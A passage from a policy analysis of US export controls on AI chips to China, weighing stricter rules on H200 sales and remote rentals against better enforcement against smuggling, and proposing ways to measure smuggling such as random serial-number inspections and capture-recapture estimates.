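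Whether stricter rules or better enforcement would reduce access more depends on the date. Perfect enforcement of the 2025 rules would have removed 660,000 H100e. A complete ban with the same leakage would have removed 1.1 million, so a stricter rule could have achieved more in 2025. But 760,000 of that reduction would have come from restricting rentals, which BIS did in November 2026. A ban on the remaining legal chip sales would have removed only 340,000, about half as much as perfect enforcement.

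Future policy can affect only new supply, where the gap between the two channels is wider. Smugglers brought in about 480,000 H100e in 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, compared with about 40,000 licensed H200s up to November 2026. If both channels continued at those rates, perfect enforcement would remove 16 times as much compute as banning the H200 again.

### Where the ranking flips

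A ban does more than perfect enforcement when the lawful supply, reduced by leakage, is larger than the smuggled supply. Epoch AI's range for smuggling is wide enough to produce either result:

| Smuggled through 2025 | Leakage | Perfect enforcement removes | Ban on chips and rentals removes | Ban on chips alone removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 11% | 290,000 | 1.32 million | 410,000 |
| 660,000 | 26% | 660,000 | 1.10 million | 340,000 |
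| 1.6 million | 63% | 1.6 million | 550,000 | 170,000 |

Enforcement becomes the larger factor once smuggling exceeds about 940,000 H100e if rentals are included, or about 390,000 if only chips are counted. The ranking depends much less on China's assumed share of the market. Raising that share to 30 percent or lowering it to 15 changes the estimated effect of the controls a great deal but doesn't change the ranking in the middle row.

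The dies from TSMC could matter more. If perfect enforcement had also kept them from Huawei, and SMIC could not have replaced them, it would have removed up to another 700,000 H100e. Enforcement would then have removed more compute than a complete ban, even in 2025, when large rentals were still legal.

Beijing could reverse the ranking for 2027 by admitting more H200s. If China would otherwise admit more than about 650,000 in a year, an export ban on the chip would remove more compute than perfect enforcement against smuggling. BIS has already approved more than that number, and about 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November.

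Perfect enforcement is also an unfair standard, because no government stops all smuggling, while an official can refuse a licence in an afternoon. If better enforcement had only halved smuggling through 2025, it would have removed 330,000 H100e, almost the same amount as the ban on legal chips.

### Each changes what the other can do

These calculations hold leakage fixed, but a stricter rule gives smugglers more customers. In the example, legal and smuggled chips together supplied 1.12 million H100e, or 37 percent of what China would have bought. A total ban on chips would therefore leave that supply unchanged if it pushed leakage from 26 to 37 percent. Epoch AI thinks tighter rules increased smuggling in 2025, although smugglers replaced little of the memory bandwidth lost when H20 sales stopped.

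Better enforcement can likewise push buyers into legal channels. If half of the buyers who lost their smuggled chips in 2025 had rented the same compute in Malaysia instead, perfect enforcement would have cut China's access by 330,000 H100e instead of 660,000. Investigators could not have stopped the new rentals, which were legal. The November 2026 rule makes such a switch much harder, so it may have doubled the amount of compute that stopping a smuggler keeps from China, in addition to its direct effect on rentals.

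In its December scenarios, Rhodium Group similarly treats closing off both smuggling and unregulated rentals as a precondition for any coherent policy. If Washington did that but let Chinese companies rent from large American cloud providers, Rhodium expects the American lead in compute to peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Its stricter scenario, with a 2027 lead of 12 times, combines several measures, so it doesn't isolate the effect of each.

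### A count by data centre

The most useful evidence would be the count by data centre that McGuire proposed in his comments for the Council on Foreign Relations, together with a record of how many chips remain in each. Nvidia knows which chips it sold, server makers know where they shipped them, and data centre operators know who uses them, but nobody has combined this information.

If nearly all the chips were in place and serving Chinese tenants, lawful renting would have been the main channel, which would support analysts who stress the content of the rules. If a large share were missing, enforcement would be the bigger problem. The count should also cover the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, and they believe that the largest share of smuggled chips is re-exported from America.

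For a chip count to be credible, someone independent of Nvidia would have to match serial numbers against sales records. According to Grunewald, two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told US officials it had visited said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the extra warehouses.

### Random inspections

A full count could take years, but a random sample could quickly narrow the estimate of smuggling. Suppose exporters have sent 1 million restricted chips to Southeast Asia. BIS draws 400 serial numbers at random from the sales records and asks the owners to show it those chips, but 40 of them can't be found. BIS would then estimate that 10 percent of the million are missing, with a 95 percent interval of about 7 to 13 percent, or 70,000 to 130,000 chips.

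In this invented example, if known cases explain 25,000 of the missing chips, the detection rate is about 25 percent, and almost certainly between 19 and 36 percent. Epoch AI's current range is 10 to 80 percent, so 400 checks would remove most of the uncertainty in its estimate for the region.

BIS would have to draw the sample from exporters' records, because a data centre's own inventory would leave out any missing chips. It would also have to find out where those chips went, since a chip missing from Malaysia could be in Russia instead of China.

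Finding very few missing chips would put smuggling near the low end of the range and strengthen the case for working on the rules. Finding many would strengthen the case for enforcement, but the next step would depend on how many of them BIS already knew about. If it knew about most, the problem would be slow prosecutions and weak penalties, so more investigators would help little. If it knew about hardly any, enforcers would first need to get better at detecting smuggling schemes.

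### Comparing separate lists of cases

Analysts could estimate the number of smuggling schemes with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, then check how many fish in a second catch are marked.

In an invented example, prosecutors know of 20 schemes and journalists, working separately, have found 15. Six schemes are on both lists. The journalists therefore found 6 of the prosecutors' 20, or 30 percent. If they were equally likely to find any other scheme, their 15 are 30 percent of all schemes, and the total is 50. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap:

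| Schemes on both lists | Estimated total | Schemes known to anyone | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25 | 23 | 92% |
| 6 | 50 | 29 | 58% |
| 2 | 150 | 33 | 22% |

A large overlap would suggest that investigators have found most of the trade, strengthening the case for further work on the rules, while a small one would suggest that much of it is still hidden and that enforcement matters more.

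The method fails if the lists influence each other. Reporters read indictments and prosecutors read newspapers, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Large schemes are also easier for both groups to find, which biases the estimate in the same direction. An analyst could partly correct for these problems by estimating large and small schemes separately, and by counting only cases that each side found before the other published anything about them. This would still estimate only the number of schemes, and the amount of compute would depend on how large the hidden ones are.

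Existing public lists are not good enough. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's tables, one for chips leaving the supply chain and one for chips on sale in China, but this overlap arose because the same reporting covered both the diversion and the sale. C4ADS built a more independent list from trade data and Chinese government records. It found 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million, and at least 56 chips that Chinese universities had bought. These are far smaller than the Super Micro case, so the list could help estimate the number of small smugglers but is of little use for large ones. The Justice Department has the best second list, because its sealed investigations include cases that no journalist knows about.

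### Before and after November 2026

The November rule on remote access imposed a licence requirement on a very large supply of compute at a known date, so it should provide the best natural experiment since the H20 stop. The results will mean little until 17 February 2027, the deadline for existing tenants. The most important numbers will be how much compute Chinese companies still rent abroad and the price of a banned server in Shenzhen relative to its American price.

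| What happens after February 2027 | Likely explanation | Which side it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Rentals fall and the price ratio rises | Smugglers can't replace the lost rentals | Rules |
| Rentals fall and the price ratio falls | Unwanted servers from Southeast Asia are reaching China | Enforcement |
| Rentals hold up, with licences | Officials are approving Chinese tenants | Rules |
| Rentals hold up, without licences | Tenants are hiding behind front companies | Enforcement |

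The price ratio could also fall if Beijing let the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland, so analysts would have to check Chinese import figures before attributing the fall to smuggling.

Other measures began in the same weeks, which makes the rule's effect harder to isolate. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, and Nvidia reportedly halted server shipments to four countries in the region. Nanos and colleagues also report that banks have paused loans for related projects.

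Comparing countries would help identify what reduced rentals by Chinese tenants. The limit on those tenants applies worldwide, while the requirement to license every shipment applies to only five countries. If rentals fell as much in Japan as in Malaysia, the limit on tenants would be the likely cause. If they fell only in Southeast Asia, the shipping licences or Nvidia's own caution would be a better explanation.

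BIS will have the licence applications, but the operators' contracts record the rented volumes. If, before the rule took effect, US officials finished the map of Chinese rentals that Stanciuc described in August, mapping the rentals again in the spring of 2027 would show how much of the rented compute had disappeared.
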